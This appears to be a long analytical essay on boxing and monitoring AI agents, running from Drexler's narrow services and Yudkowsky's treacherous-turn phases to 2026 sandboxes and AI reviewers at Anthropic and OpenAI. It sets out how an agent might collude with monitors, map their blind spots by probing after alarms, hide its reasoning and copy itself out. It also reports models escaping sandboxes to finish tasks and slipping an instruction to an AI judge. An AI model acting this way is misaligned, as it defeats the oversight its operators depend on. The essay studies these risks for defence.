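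Drexler expected some people to build dangerous agents anyway, and thought that AI services could help them do it but could also help to contain the agents. AI systems could watch an agent's plans and actions, warn of trouble and sometimes intervene. In a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the book-length report and gave the examples of services trained to spot long-term planning and services that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guards have narrow tasks but need not be weak, since Drexler wrote of applying capabilities "comparable" to the agent's own. This makes his plan more plausible than guarding a strong agent with weak monitors, but it gives less reason to hope that a small, inexpensive classifier would be enough.

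Drexler assumed that good actors would have very capable services for a while before anyone had a dangerous agent, and could use that time to build defences. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, asked why somebody wouldn't assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an agent would have little advantage over the services themselves, but disagreed. In image recognition and language, single systems trained end to end had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts, and Shah expected a unified agent to do the same.

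The doubters were closer to being right. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He seemed to picture a separate model, trained from scratch, for each job. Drexler has since acknowledged that he didn't expect one general technology to provide so many services, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. He still holds that generality helps with specialisation, since developers can adapt a broad model to a narrow role. This is true, but it also means that developers can easily build an agent and its guard from the same model.

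### Could the guards and the prisoner collude?

Drexler devoted a chapter to arguing against the objection that AI systems used to monitor other AI systems will collude with them. He considered superhuman question-answering systems, none of which people could trust on its own. In his proposal, several systems suggest answers and others look for flaws in them. He argued that dishonest answers survive only if the whole group colludes, and that designers can make this very hard.

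Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion between AI systems difficult. Collusion is harder when many systems have to join in, and when a single defector can spoil the scheme. Systems with different histories and opposed objectives have less to gain from the same outcome. Systems can't reward loyalty or punish betrayal when decisions are one-off and hidden from the others, whereas people in repeated dealings often keep an unspoken bargain this way. A system that doesn't know who else is involved, or what they know, has trouble finding partners. Drexler thought good engineering would produce most of these conditions anyway, because designers want varied critics, which catch more mistakes, and can run fixed copies of a system that carry no memory from one problem to the next.

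He was describing a panel of advisers. A boxed agent that repairs software, with monitors reading its record, fits his conditions less well:

| Condition that disrupts collusion | A boxed software agent and its monitors |
|---|---|
| Many systems | Each monitor costs money and time, so there may be only one or two |
| One defector is enough | Holds if any monitor can raise the alarm alone, at the price of more false alarms |
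| Different designs, histories and objectives | Fails in part if the agent and monitor come from the same model |
| One-off decisions that others can't observe | The agent takes many steps in a row, though operators can clear the monitor's memory between runs |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Operators can keep details back, but both systems may have read about monitoring in training |

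The first and third conditions depend on each other. Suppose, pessimistically, that each critic would go along with a dishonest plan 90% of the time. If 20 critics decide independently, all of them go along only 12% of the time. If they always decide the same way, the figure stays at 90% however many there are. Drexler put great weight on differences between critics for this reason, and later wrote that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". He thinks developers can get some of this diversity by training and instructing copies of one model differently. How much they get has to be measured, as does the overlap between what two monitors miss.

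One researcher who drew on Drexler's work for his own plan found the argument convincing, but thought it required careful design and large groups of systems. He expected collusion between just two unconstrained systems to become nearly certain as their abilities approached superintelligence. An agent and its monitor are also two systems, but their abilities are moderate and operators can restrict what passes between them, so his concern doesn't directly apply.

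An older worry is that superintelligent systems would deduce each other's existence from slight evidence and cooperate without communicating. Drexler replied that systems capable of this would also deduce that deceiving people together was risky, because some of the others were hostile judges. He agreed with Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that nobody had spelled out the argument for robust collusion well enough to assess it. The worry seems remote for a moderately capable agent, which would have to find its accomplice through channels that the operators can at least try to watch.

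All this concerns whether a monitor would be willing to help an agent. A monitor that would never do so may still fail to detect what the agent is doing, and with moderately capable agents, containment seems more likely to fail for that reason.

### What narrow guards have in their favour

People often defend narrow guards by arguing that checking is easier than doing. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as drawing up a timetable for a large school, which is hard, although a simple program can quickly check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Gwern Branwen, who is otherwise sceptical of tool AI, grants in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people can check some answers easily, and can check others with more effort by taking a random sample.

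A guard, however, usually has to answer a harder sort of question. Someone who claims that 10,000 lines of code contain a trap can point to it, but to confirm that there is no trap, the guard has to consider every line and how the lines work together. Operators can sometimes substitute an easier question, such as whether an agent has touched a file outside an approved list, which a very simple program can answer without considering why the agent did it. Like the cautious checker allowed by the 2021 theorem, such a rule will also stop a good deal of harmless work.

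Random sampling works better against long schemes than short ones. Suppose a strong but slow checker examines 5% of an agent's steps, chosen at random. It has only a 5% chance of seeing a one-step harmful act, but a 79% chance of seeing at least one step of a 30-step scheme. Sampling catches the scheme only if a single step looks wrong on close examination, and none of the steps in Armstrong's list of harmless-looking steps would.

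A second advantage of narrow guards is that they have little reason to side with the agent. Drexler's argument about bounded tasks seems sound for a program that only scores entries in a log, because its score does not depend on any later state of the world. The argument is weaker for a monitor built on a language model. Drexler himself has observed that such models can show intelligence without having goals, yet readily play the part of a system that has them, depending on what they read. Since a monitor has to read what the agent writes, the agent's text could lead it to play that part.

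The main advantage of a narrow guard may be that it is easier to test than a general agent, because it has only one job. Its developers can stage 300 escape attempts, and if it catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. No comparable test would show how a general agent will behave in every job a customer might give it. However, an agent that is trying to escape may use methods unlike those in the test. Dai made a related criticism of services that would assess the effects of new technology, arguing that any service based on narrow AI could easily miss what was new because it would have few past cases to learn from.

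### What counts against them

A monitor has to cover every kind of harmful act, because the agent can choose which kind to attempt. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful acts in each of nine categories but only 20% in a tenth. If tests draw equally on all ten, it will catch about 91% of the harmful acts in them. An agent that knows about the weak category will use only that one and evade the monitor 80% of the time.

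To exploit the monitor's weakness, though, the agent has to know what it is, and a moderately capable agent may have no safe way to find out. If it picks a category blindly, it has a 91% chance of getting caught on its first attempt. Vinge's prisoner could have worked out the weakness by thought alone, but a less capable one would probably have to experiment. The guard's advantage therefore depends on what people do after the first alarm. If they stop the run and investigate, experimenting is risky for the agent. If they dismiss the alarm and let the agent continue, or start a new copy that can read the old one's notes, it can gradually map the monitor's blind spots with little risk.

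A deeper objection is that a guard able to understand a general agent may have to be general itself. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), raised it in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) against a plan to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point spread suddenly into many new fields, and that its ideas would become unreadable to the second system. If the second system did keep up, he argued, it would need a great deal of ability to decode an alien mind, and people would have to find a way to keep the second system honest too.

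His argument depends on the sudden jump in ability. An agent that is only about as able as a skilled person hasn't made that jump, and a monitor of similar ability should still be able to make sense of much of what it does. Not every guard needs to understand the agent, either. A program that blocks all traffic to unknown addresses works equally well whatever the agent's reasons for wanting to connect. The objection is strongest where the harm depends on meaning, as when an agent has permission to change a program and the guard must decide whether a change is an honest repair.

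Drexler partly addressed that case too, arguing that a system can know a great deal and still do only one bounded task. Good translation, for example, draws on history, chemistry, sport and human motives, but the system outputs only a sentence in another language. A guard with a similarly narrow role could understand software as well as the agent does and output only a score. This seems right, but such a guard would cost more to run than a small classifier, be harder to test, and probably share much of its training with the agent.

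### Why people keep turning tools into agents

Branwen objects that market competition will push people to turn tool AIs into agents. A person who has to approve each step slows the process, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. If an AI takes nine minutes over a job and a person takes one minute to approve it, dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, approval takes up more than half of the total time, and dropping it more than doubles the output. The clearest example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is chess. In contests between teams that combined people and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.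 Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but thinks the competitive pressure will never go away.

The argument is strongest against human guards. An AI monitor that takes half a second adds almost nothing to a nine-minute job, so the pressure to remove people from the process is also a reason to replace them with monitors. A monitor still costs money each time it blocks a harmless step or raises an alarm that has to wait for a person.

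Branwen also claims that agents are more *intelligent* than tools, which matters for the monitors too. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so with enough experience it should never do worse, and it does better when choosing what to look at next is useful. Clinical trials that adjust as results come in, for example, can often stop sooner than trials with a fixed plan. Similarly, a monitor that can open another log, or run a suspicious program in isolation, will catch more than one that reads a fixed record. Operators who want better monitors will be tempted to give them these powers. They would then have a second agent, with access to sensitive systems and a clear view of how the first one is guarded.

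In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong thought a tool might cause itself to become an agent. He considered a tool whose task is to find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more intelligent than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not include this step explicitly. It might have that result as a side effect, or might lead people to consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out whatever it recommends.

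A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest the plan he had described. He called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a similar one he had made before, and it applies only to systems that search for plans. A monitor that scores each step from 1 to 10 doesn't recommend anything, so it has no opportunity to recommend itself. Another reader asked how to keep people from gradually making a tool more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea. This could happen without any scheming by the tool, and the danger applies equally to monitors.

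### Too weak, or an agent after all

Soares also briefly attacked Drexler's whole approach in his post. He expected that if people divided AI into separate services, either the services would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and not matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the entire problem of controlling it.

Soares published this passage under his own name in 2022, in an exchange with an invented speaker called "Imaginary Eric", but Drexler later attributed it to a language model. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad and is a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had quoted it while answering likely criticisms of a plan of his own. As a joke, he also posted an enthusiastic comment on the plan by "GPT-3.5-Nate", which he had produced by giving a language model some of Soares's criticism to imitate. Drexler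 then replied to the quoted passage as the work of "GTP-Nate", apparently taking it for part of the joke.

Drexler replies in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that the objection mixes up two things, and that his argument about collusion does not assume any need to limit the intelligence of the parts. *The Open Agency Model* develops the same idea, with people guiding the work and AI systems handling planning and implementation as separate roles. This answers the charge of weakness, since any role can go to a very capable system, but it accepts the other half of the dilemma. One part may well be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and safety then depends on the rest of the arrangement, including the conditions in the table above.

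Soares also objected that plans of this type avoid the central problem without solving it. Davidad was willing to accept that description of his own plan, if the central problem means building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He wanted something that would serve in the meantime. Anyone who wants to box a moderately capable agent can give the same answer, because a guard has a much smaller job than the services Soares had in mind. Those services were supposed to make the world safe before somebody built an uncontrolled superintelligence. A guard only has to notice when one agent does something it shouldn't, so a system far too limited to make the world safe might still work as a guard.

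### The optimistic view in two sentences

A comment on the physicist Max Tegmark's 2024 essay about the race to build superintelligence makes a more direct case for monitoring agents than the earlier literature does. The commenter expected the first general AI to be a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and carries its requests to other programs. A single monitor could examine everything the model sends to be turned into a running program, and check whatever the model saves to long-term memory for bad plans or hidden messages. The commenter wrote that a superintelligence would probably escape such a scaffold, but that "it seems unlikely that an AGI could".

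The commenter called this the future of tool AI, but the term's meaning had changed considerably by then. By Karnofsky's definition, a system that executes its own plans is an agent, even if something is monitoring it. Chalmers and others had already made the same concession about superintelligence from the opposite side. The comment adds two places to put the guards. Both are good choices because everything the agent runs or remembers has to pass through them in a form that other software can copy and read.

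The comment gives one reason for confidence, which is that an AI will find it much harder to do anything evil while people watch its every move. This is persuasive for an agent whose plans look evil when written down, but less so for one that crosses a boundary only to finish its job, because its notes may read like ordinary, diligent work.

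## Whether an early system would try to leave and be seen, 2021 to 2022

In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how long an AI would let people see its harmful plans. Tallinn had written notes on a debate between Yudkowsky and another safety researcher, Richard Ngo, and Yudkowsky replied in the margin. Tallinn asked what it would concretely mean for a system in training to reach the "treacherous turn", the point where an AI that has behaved well while weak starts working against its operators. Yudkowsky divided the turn into five phases, but warned that an AI might skip some of them or take another path.

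### From open plotting to the last move

In the *overt plotting* phase, the AI has realised that it could get more of what it wants by taking control of its surroundings, but not that it should hide this from its operators, so anyone who looks can see it planning. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that the second realisation would come after the first, perhaps long after. But he expected the operators to find some reason to carry on, possibly after training away the visible signs.

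In the *hiding and biding* phase, the AI understands its operators well enough to see that it will do better by waiting. It stops plotting, and an observer sees a well-behaved system. If the operators have just tried to correct the AI, the correction will seem to have worked.

The *escape* phase begins when the AI judges that waiting has become riskier than acting. Its obvious move is to copy itself somewhere unmonitored. Yudkowsky expected a sensible AI to wait until it was very confident of getting away with this, so an observer would usually see nothing. The AI might never make a copy, because if it could leave at any time, it would already have escaped in every way that mattered.

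In the *doomed* phase, the AI correctly estimates that its chance of winning is above 90% but waits to raise it further, and observers see nothing unusual. In the *terminal* phase, it acts, and observers have no time to respond.

Yudkowsky was imagining an AI whose goal is to get as much of the universe as it can. Such an AI loses by waiting because distant galaxies drift out of reach. A reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the part of the universe anyone could still affect shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. An AI with a 90% chance of winning would therefore gain by waiting a year if that raised its chances by more than about two in ten billion.

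A moderately capable agent has much less reason to wait. Let p be its chance of getting out if it tries now, q its chance if it waits, and r the chance that its developers retrain or replace it in the meantime. If it cares only about getting out, it should wait when (1 − r) × q is greater than p. With p at 5% and q at 90%, it should wait unless r exceeds about 94%. But an agent that stops learning when its training ends may have little chance of improving that much. If p is still 5% but q is only 10%, it should try now whenever r is above 50%. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he said an AI might leave very early because it expected its developers to erase it.

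### A young AI loose on the internet

Even so, he thought that "a young and dumb AI" running around the internet sounded like the plot of a science-fiction film, which needs human heroes who can still stop the AI. An AI with any sense would avoid giving them the chance. He called it "an overly specific miracle" for an AI to be clever enough to get out but foolish enough to attract attention afterwards, when it could have kept hiding and gathering computing power.

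He did not rule it out, because an AI might misjudge the moment and people might catch it after it had copied itself. He also said his own habits could mislead him here, since his scenarios favoured predictable endpoints and orderly steps, whereas real events might start earlier and more chaotically than he could foresee.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that skill at escaping and judgment about when to escape develop more or less together. Taylor later described skill at hacking without the judgment to match, the combination Yudkowsky thought would take a miracle. If Taylor is right, clumsy escapes should be fairly common among moderately capable agents.

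Yudkowsky's side later accepted that early signs had appeared. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs had tried to escape in laboratory tests, though only a small fraction of the time and in contrived settings, and that people responded with "a collective shrug". This matches his prediction about operators. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that early safety arguments often assumed there would be no public, survivable display of misalignment before a catastrophe, but that uneven abilities and slower progress have weakened this assumption. Yudkowsky's first phase allows for such a display, but he doubted that people would make good use of it.

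### How a system would learn to hide

Tallinn agreed that once an AI was hiding and biding its time, Yudkowsky's prophecy had in practice come true, but he couldn't see how training would produce such an AI. He was used to explaining the control problem with a gridworld, a toy world of squares in which a program searches through every possible course of action, including those that affect its own off button. This explanation had persuaded a well-known AI researcher who used to dismiss the problem as anthropomorphism. Open plotting is easy to explain this way, since the program only has to include its operators in the search. Hiding seemed different to Tallinn because the search would have to produce a second, disguised search that took account of itself and of the people and tools examining it.

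Yudkowsky answered with five steps:

1. The system repeats what has worked before, without imagination. It plots openly only if training happened to reward plotting.
2. It can imagine. It uses a model of the world to find new actions, so it may plot even though no plot has ever earned it anything.
3. It plans over longer periods, beyond a single round of a game.
4. It hides its actions, having worked out that people exist and how they would react to visible plotting.
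5. It hides its thoughts, having worked out that people can read those too.

He thought the sharpest changes came between the first and second steps and between the fourth and fifth. Getting from the third to the fourth was "nearly trivial", because a planner whose model of the world includes people will predict how they respond to what they see. Tallinn could match the first four steps to familiar kinds of program, such as those that play board games by looking ahead, but he couldn't build a gridworld version of the fifth. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much harder.

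A long gap before the fifth step would help people guarding a box, because an agent at the fourth step behaves well but anyone who can read its reasoning can still catch it. Developers in 2021 had almost no access to a model's reasoning. Later models that write out their reasoning provide some.

A system can end up with hidden thoughts without working out that somebody is reading them. If developers train against the bad thoughts they detect, they remove those and leave the ones their detector misses. Yudkowsky repeated this warning in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, saying that training against a detector partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad ones that are harder to detect.

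Trying one correction after another until the plotting stops has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each correction has a 5% chance of removing the aim to escape and a 15% chance of removing only the signs of it. After ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that the plotting has disappeared. If it has, there is only a one-in-four chance that the aim has gone too. Further attempts make the plotting more likely to disappear but don't change that one-in-four chance.

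One reader replied that most safety researchers rejected a premise behind Yudkowsky's pessimism, that corrections which pass careful tests on weaker systems will fail suddenly and invisibly as systems become more capable. The premise matters less for a moderately capable agent whose abilities aren't growing, because developers can test the same agent they plan to use. However, the agent might still behave differently when it recognises a test.

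Yudkowsky also expected hiding to appear earlier in systems that learn how people model one another, for example by training on large amounts of human writing. Agents built on language models learn this way, so on his account such an agent could know that plotting looks bad while it was still a poor planner.

### Boxing a system in order to study it

In August 2022, participants in a training programme for safety researchers posted a proposal on LessWrong for boxing a system while people tried to give it the aims they intended. They described the work as a game in which an AI emerges in a box, defined as a collection of failsafes, and may try to get out at any point in training or testing. Researchers who notice in time can retrain it, adjust it or shelve the project. The game ends when the AI escapes or its developers release it, and the participants assumed that overconfident managers or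 competition would eventually force a release. The box is meant to give people time to study the system before then.

Researchers need channels to study a boxed AI, and each channel also gives the AI a way to influence whoever reads it. The proposal described manipulation of the researchers as probably the likeliest way for the box to fail. It advised opening a channel only when the expected scientific benefit exceeded the expected harm, and starting with the tests that reveal the most per bit. An automated test that returns a whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits, whereas a 500-word answer stored as plain text carries about 24,000. The proposal also concluded, while admitting that this was counterintuitive, that if a system is capable enough, removing a researcher or a tool for inspecting the system's inner workings may make the box safer than adding one would.

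Suppose that releasing a misaligned system would be as bad as letting one escape. A new channel is worth opening if it raises the chance of catching a misaligned system by more than it raises the chance that such a system gets out. If reading an agent's answers raises the chance of catching it from 40% to 60%, people should read them unless doing so adds more than 20 percentage points to its chance of escape. Reading a superintelligence's answers might add that much. Reading the answers of an agent about as persuasive as a skilled person probably wouldn't if no reader could release it alone, although the AI-box experiments make this less certain. For a moderately capable agent, closer monitoring therefore seems worth the added risk of escape.

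The proposal's main evidence about manipulation was the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's language model LaMDA. He came to believe that it was sentient, shared confidential information about it and lost his job. LaMDA almost certainly did not plan this, so the case shows that a system can sway an informed tester without trying. However, Lemoine did not release the model itself.

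The authors conceded that bits are a crude measure of risk, since people judge better when they have time to think, and that it is hard to predict what an experiment will teach. They suggested testing boxes with a variant of the AI-box game. The gatekeeper would earn points when the AI player answered scientific questions correctly and lose many if the AI player got out. This would test whether a box was useful as well as secure.

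John Wentworth, who had supervised the project, thought that boxing would add very little. Once an unfriendly and "decently-capable" AI is running in a box, he wrote, "we're probably already dead". He would still use a box because it takes little effort, but he wanted the main effort to go into building systems that don't need one. Another commenter compared a box that simulates a world to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers test designs that fail. Someone objected that an aircraft that fails in a wind tunnel doesn't then get out and crash in real life. The disagreement is largely about how capable the system is. A further commenter argued for boxing systems at near-human level, just as he used a password even though the best criminal in the world could probably get into his bank account.

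### What a few months would be worth

A more modest case for boxing appears in *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a 2022 LessWrong thread. One participant said that most people had given up on containing AI. Another asked why, and used chess to show that a large enough handicap can make up for a large gap in ability. The chess program Stockfish would beat him every time even without its queen, he said, but he could usually win if it lost its rooks as well.

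A third participant recalled that the community had mostly stopped talking about boxing, so AI companies felt no pressure to contain their systems, and OpenAI had already experimented with giving one access to the web. Someone replied that people broadly agreed boxing would not contain AI for long if its abilities kept improving, but disagreed on whether to do it anyway. The reply added that boxing, done well, might buy "a few months or maybe even years", provided that progress was not too sudden. LessWrong's own reference page, *AI Boxing (Containment)*, likewise says that boxing an AGI is unlikely to work in the long term, but that trying may add some safety. Even Yudkowsky's 2022 list says that boxing can work on "relatively weak AGIs".

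How much time a better box adds depends on how fast AI systems improve compared with the box. Suppose the better box can hold systems m points more capable than the old one could, on some scale of ability, and systems gain g points a year. The extra time is then m / g years. With a margin of 10 points and a gain of 20 points a year, that is six months. If the operators also strengthen the box by b points a year, the extra time becomes m / (g − b) years, so a b of 15 extends the six months to two years. If b is at least g, the box can hold the systems indefinitely. This is a good argument for using AI systems as guards, because progress in AI then improves the guards along with the agents.

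Even a few months could be a large part of the time available. Yudkowsky thought the period of rapid improvement before an AI began its climb to superintelligence might last months, or perhaps a couple of years.

A box gains time only if developers use it. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, also from the material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "They won't", because companies make more money from AIs that can read email, browse the web and run code. It adds that even a sealed box would fail, because if the AI could talk only to one person, Alice, and she built what it described without understanding it, she would be acting as its arms and legs. This argument is persuasive for inventions beyond human understanding, but a moderately capable agent mostly produces work that a skilled Alice could follow if she had time to read it.

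### What each view predicts of a moderately capable agent

None of these writers had such an agent to observe, and a participant in the 2022 thread knew of no AI system that could plan over days or weeks in the real world. Their views still lead to different expectations.

| View | Will the agent try to leave? | What will people see? | What would count against the view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's phases | Seldom, once it understands its operators, unless it expects them to erase it | Open plotting at first, then good behaviour | Many agents that get out and make little effort to hide |
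| The 2022 boxing proposal | Possibly, at any time in training or testing | Some failed attempts, and successes that mostly begin with a manipulated researcher | Escapes that mostly use faults in software and involve no persuasion |
| Boxing buys time | The view makes no prediction | A box that holds one generation of systems and fails against a later one | A well-made box that fails against the agents it was built for |

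Yudkowsky's view is the hardest to test, because an agent that is hiding its wish to leave and an agent that has no such wish both behave well. Staging chances to escape helps only partly. *AGI Ruin* suggests that an AI may not seriously consider escape until it fully expects to defeat its creators, and that an experiment can only approximate that situation.

The table also leaves out an agent that crosses a boundary only to finish its task, like the system in Babcock and colleagues' example whose only goal is a high score. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written after the attack of July 2026, Scott Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Yudkowsky's later phases describe the rogue kind. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task may act without regard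 to whether anyone is watching, so it could leave early, clumsily and visibly without any of the miracles Yudkowsky thought this would require.

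## Working agents in sandboxes watched by AI monitors, 2023 to June 2026

From 2023, chatbots such as ChatGPT could run the code they wrote. Within about two years, companies were selling agents that edit files and run commands on a user's own computer. Lampson had described the problem of running unchecked code in 1973, so the companies began with existing security tools. They put the agent in a sandbox, limited what it could reach and made it ask a person before doing anything risky. Later they had a second AI decide most of those requests.

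In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its own containment practice in *How we contain Claude across products*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox products have too little documentation for him to trust them, praised the account.

### Why access keeps growing

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. By May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier, and Anthropic's developers were getting more done as a result.

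Its explanation is close to Branwen's argument about competition. Once an agent can do the work of a person or a team, leaving it idle means losing so much useful work that the benefits of using it usually outweigh the risks. One exception came in April 2026, when Anthropic judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage for general release, though it expects to release similar models more widely as defenders strengthen important systems.

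An agent that fails less often can therefore bring more risk if its failures do more damage. Suppose the chance of a serious failure falls from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 100,000, while the damage from each failure rises from $10,000 to $1 million. The expected loss per task rises from $1 to $10. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the document of test results that accompanies a model), Anthropic says the model is the best-aligned it had released and also probably poses the greatest alignment risk. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much more dangerous climbs.

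Operators can check a limit on damage more easily than a reduction in the chance of failure. They can examine the sandbox to see what an agent can reach, but they have to estimate the chance of failure from rare events. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, whatever else goes wrong.

### What can go wrong, and where to defend

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The model may do harm that nobody asked for. An outsider may attack the agent, either by breaking into the software that runs it or by prompt injection (planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read).

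Most of the older debate concerned only the risk from the model itself, and Anthropic does not think that better models necessarily reduce it. Weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, much as Babcock and colleagues' imaginary game player would have done.

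The defences also fall into three groups. Limits on the environment restrict what the agent can reach. Training, instructions and AI classifiers shape what it tends to do. Limits on external content cover the tools and data that feed into it; an agent that can read a database but not change it is safe to use in many more places. AI monitors belong to the second group, which Anthropic says works only with some probability. It advises building the environment first, so that fixed limits still contain anything the monitors miss.

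One of its figures shows why a low chance of success per attempt isn't enough protection. In a prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

How strict the boundary is depends on the product, and largely on who will be using it:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the user must judge | What a failure could damage |
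|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary space on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | Little beyond that space |
| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer, inside a sandbox | Whether a command is safe | The project the agent is working on |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own | Which folder to share | The shared folder |

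A programmer can usually tell what a command will do. Most office workers can't, so asking them to approve one protects nobody, and Anthropic gives them a fixed boundary instead. (Connecting Cowork to other services extends what it can damage.)

### People who approve almost everything

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but made it ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic says that the more requests users see, the less attention they pay to each, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless.

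A sandbox in which the agent could work without asking cut requests for permission by 84%. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, so they were watching for mistakes. Anthropic doubts that this vigilance will last, since mistakes become harder to notice as agents' commands grow more ambitious and several agents work at once.

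OpenAI had the same trouble with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who turned off the restrictions altogether or approved commands they didn't understand. A sizable minority inside the company had given the agent standing permission for a very broad class of commands. The 2017 guidelines had described this danger in boxes that are awkward to use.

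### A general model with a guard's job

Both companies responded by replacing most human approvals with approvals by an AI. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a Claude model that examines each action that could do real harm before the agent carries it out. A quick check, set to err on the side of blocking, clears most actions. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again with longer reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets through a few additional dangerous actions.

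OpenAI's reviewer judges only actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who would otherwise have received all 720 requests.

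OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job than the main agent". Trębacz and colleagues explain that training the main agent to complete tasks puts pressure on it to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. Drexler had defended narrow guards on similar grounds. The new guards are general models with a limited role, whereas most people who imagined guards before language models pictured a specialised program, or a weaker mind, watching a stronger one.

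This partly answers Soares's objection that a guard would be too weak to understand a general agent. A language model can read code and work out what a command would do, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at telling what the user wanted. But the guard and the agent are now closely related models. Anthropic's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and guarded other Claude models. Buying a monitor from another company is only a partial solution, because there are few suppliers. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that almost all of them depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

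A monitor can share errors with the agent it watches, as well as with another monitor, and Anthropic's study of its checker's misses suggests how. In Anthropic's own test, the checker let through about one in six of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it took a request for some tidying up as permission for a drastic step that the user had never mentioned.

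An overeager agent probably makes the same mistake. It takes a drastic step because it thinks the user would want it to, and a checker with similar training may allow the step for the same reason. If so, the checker will miss a larger share of the harmful actions attempted by similarly trained agents than of harmful actions in general. Neither company reports a measurement of this overlap, so the size of the effect is unknown. The checker seems least likely to err independently of the agent on honest misjudgments like this one, and more likely to do so when a planted instruction has hijacked the agent, because the checker need not read that instruction.

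Anthropic tries to restore some independence by giving the two models different information. Its checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. In tests, the checker did worse when it could read more. When it read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the explanations, files and pages, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as which job to cancel, or made it up.

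Agents sometimes try to sway the AI judges that evaluate their work. Anthropic found fewer than ten cases of this during staff use of early versions of Mythos Preview. After an AI judge had repeatedly rejected its work, the model slipped the judge an instruction meant to change the verdict. Anthropic thought this was very unlikely to work on most language models.

In these products, the run usually continues after an alarm. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and tries another way, and the system halts it only after repeated refusals. This makes false alarms tolerable, because each one leads to a single retry instead of the loss of the whole job. The agent also learns something about what the guard refuses, so the design is reasonable for an agent that merely overreaches but worse for one that wants to get past the guard.

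OpenAI doesn't present its reviewer as protection against such an agent. Trębacz and colleagues write that its real traffic contains too few dangerous cases, so they measured the reviewer's misses partly on invented ones. They also write that an agent hiding its aims might act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend using other monitors too, including some that read the agent's visible reasoning.

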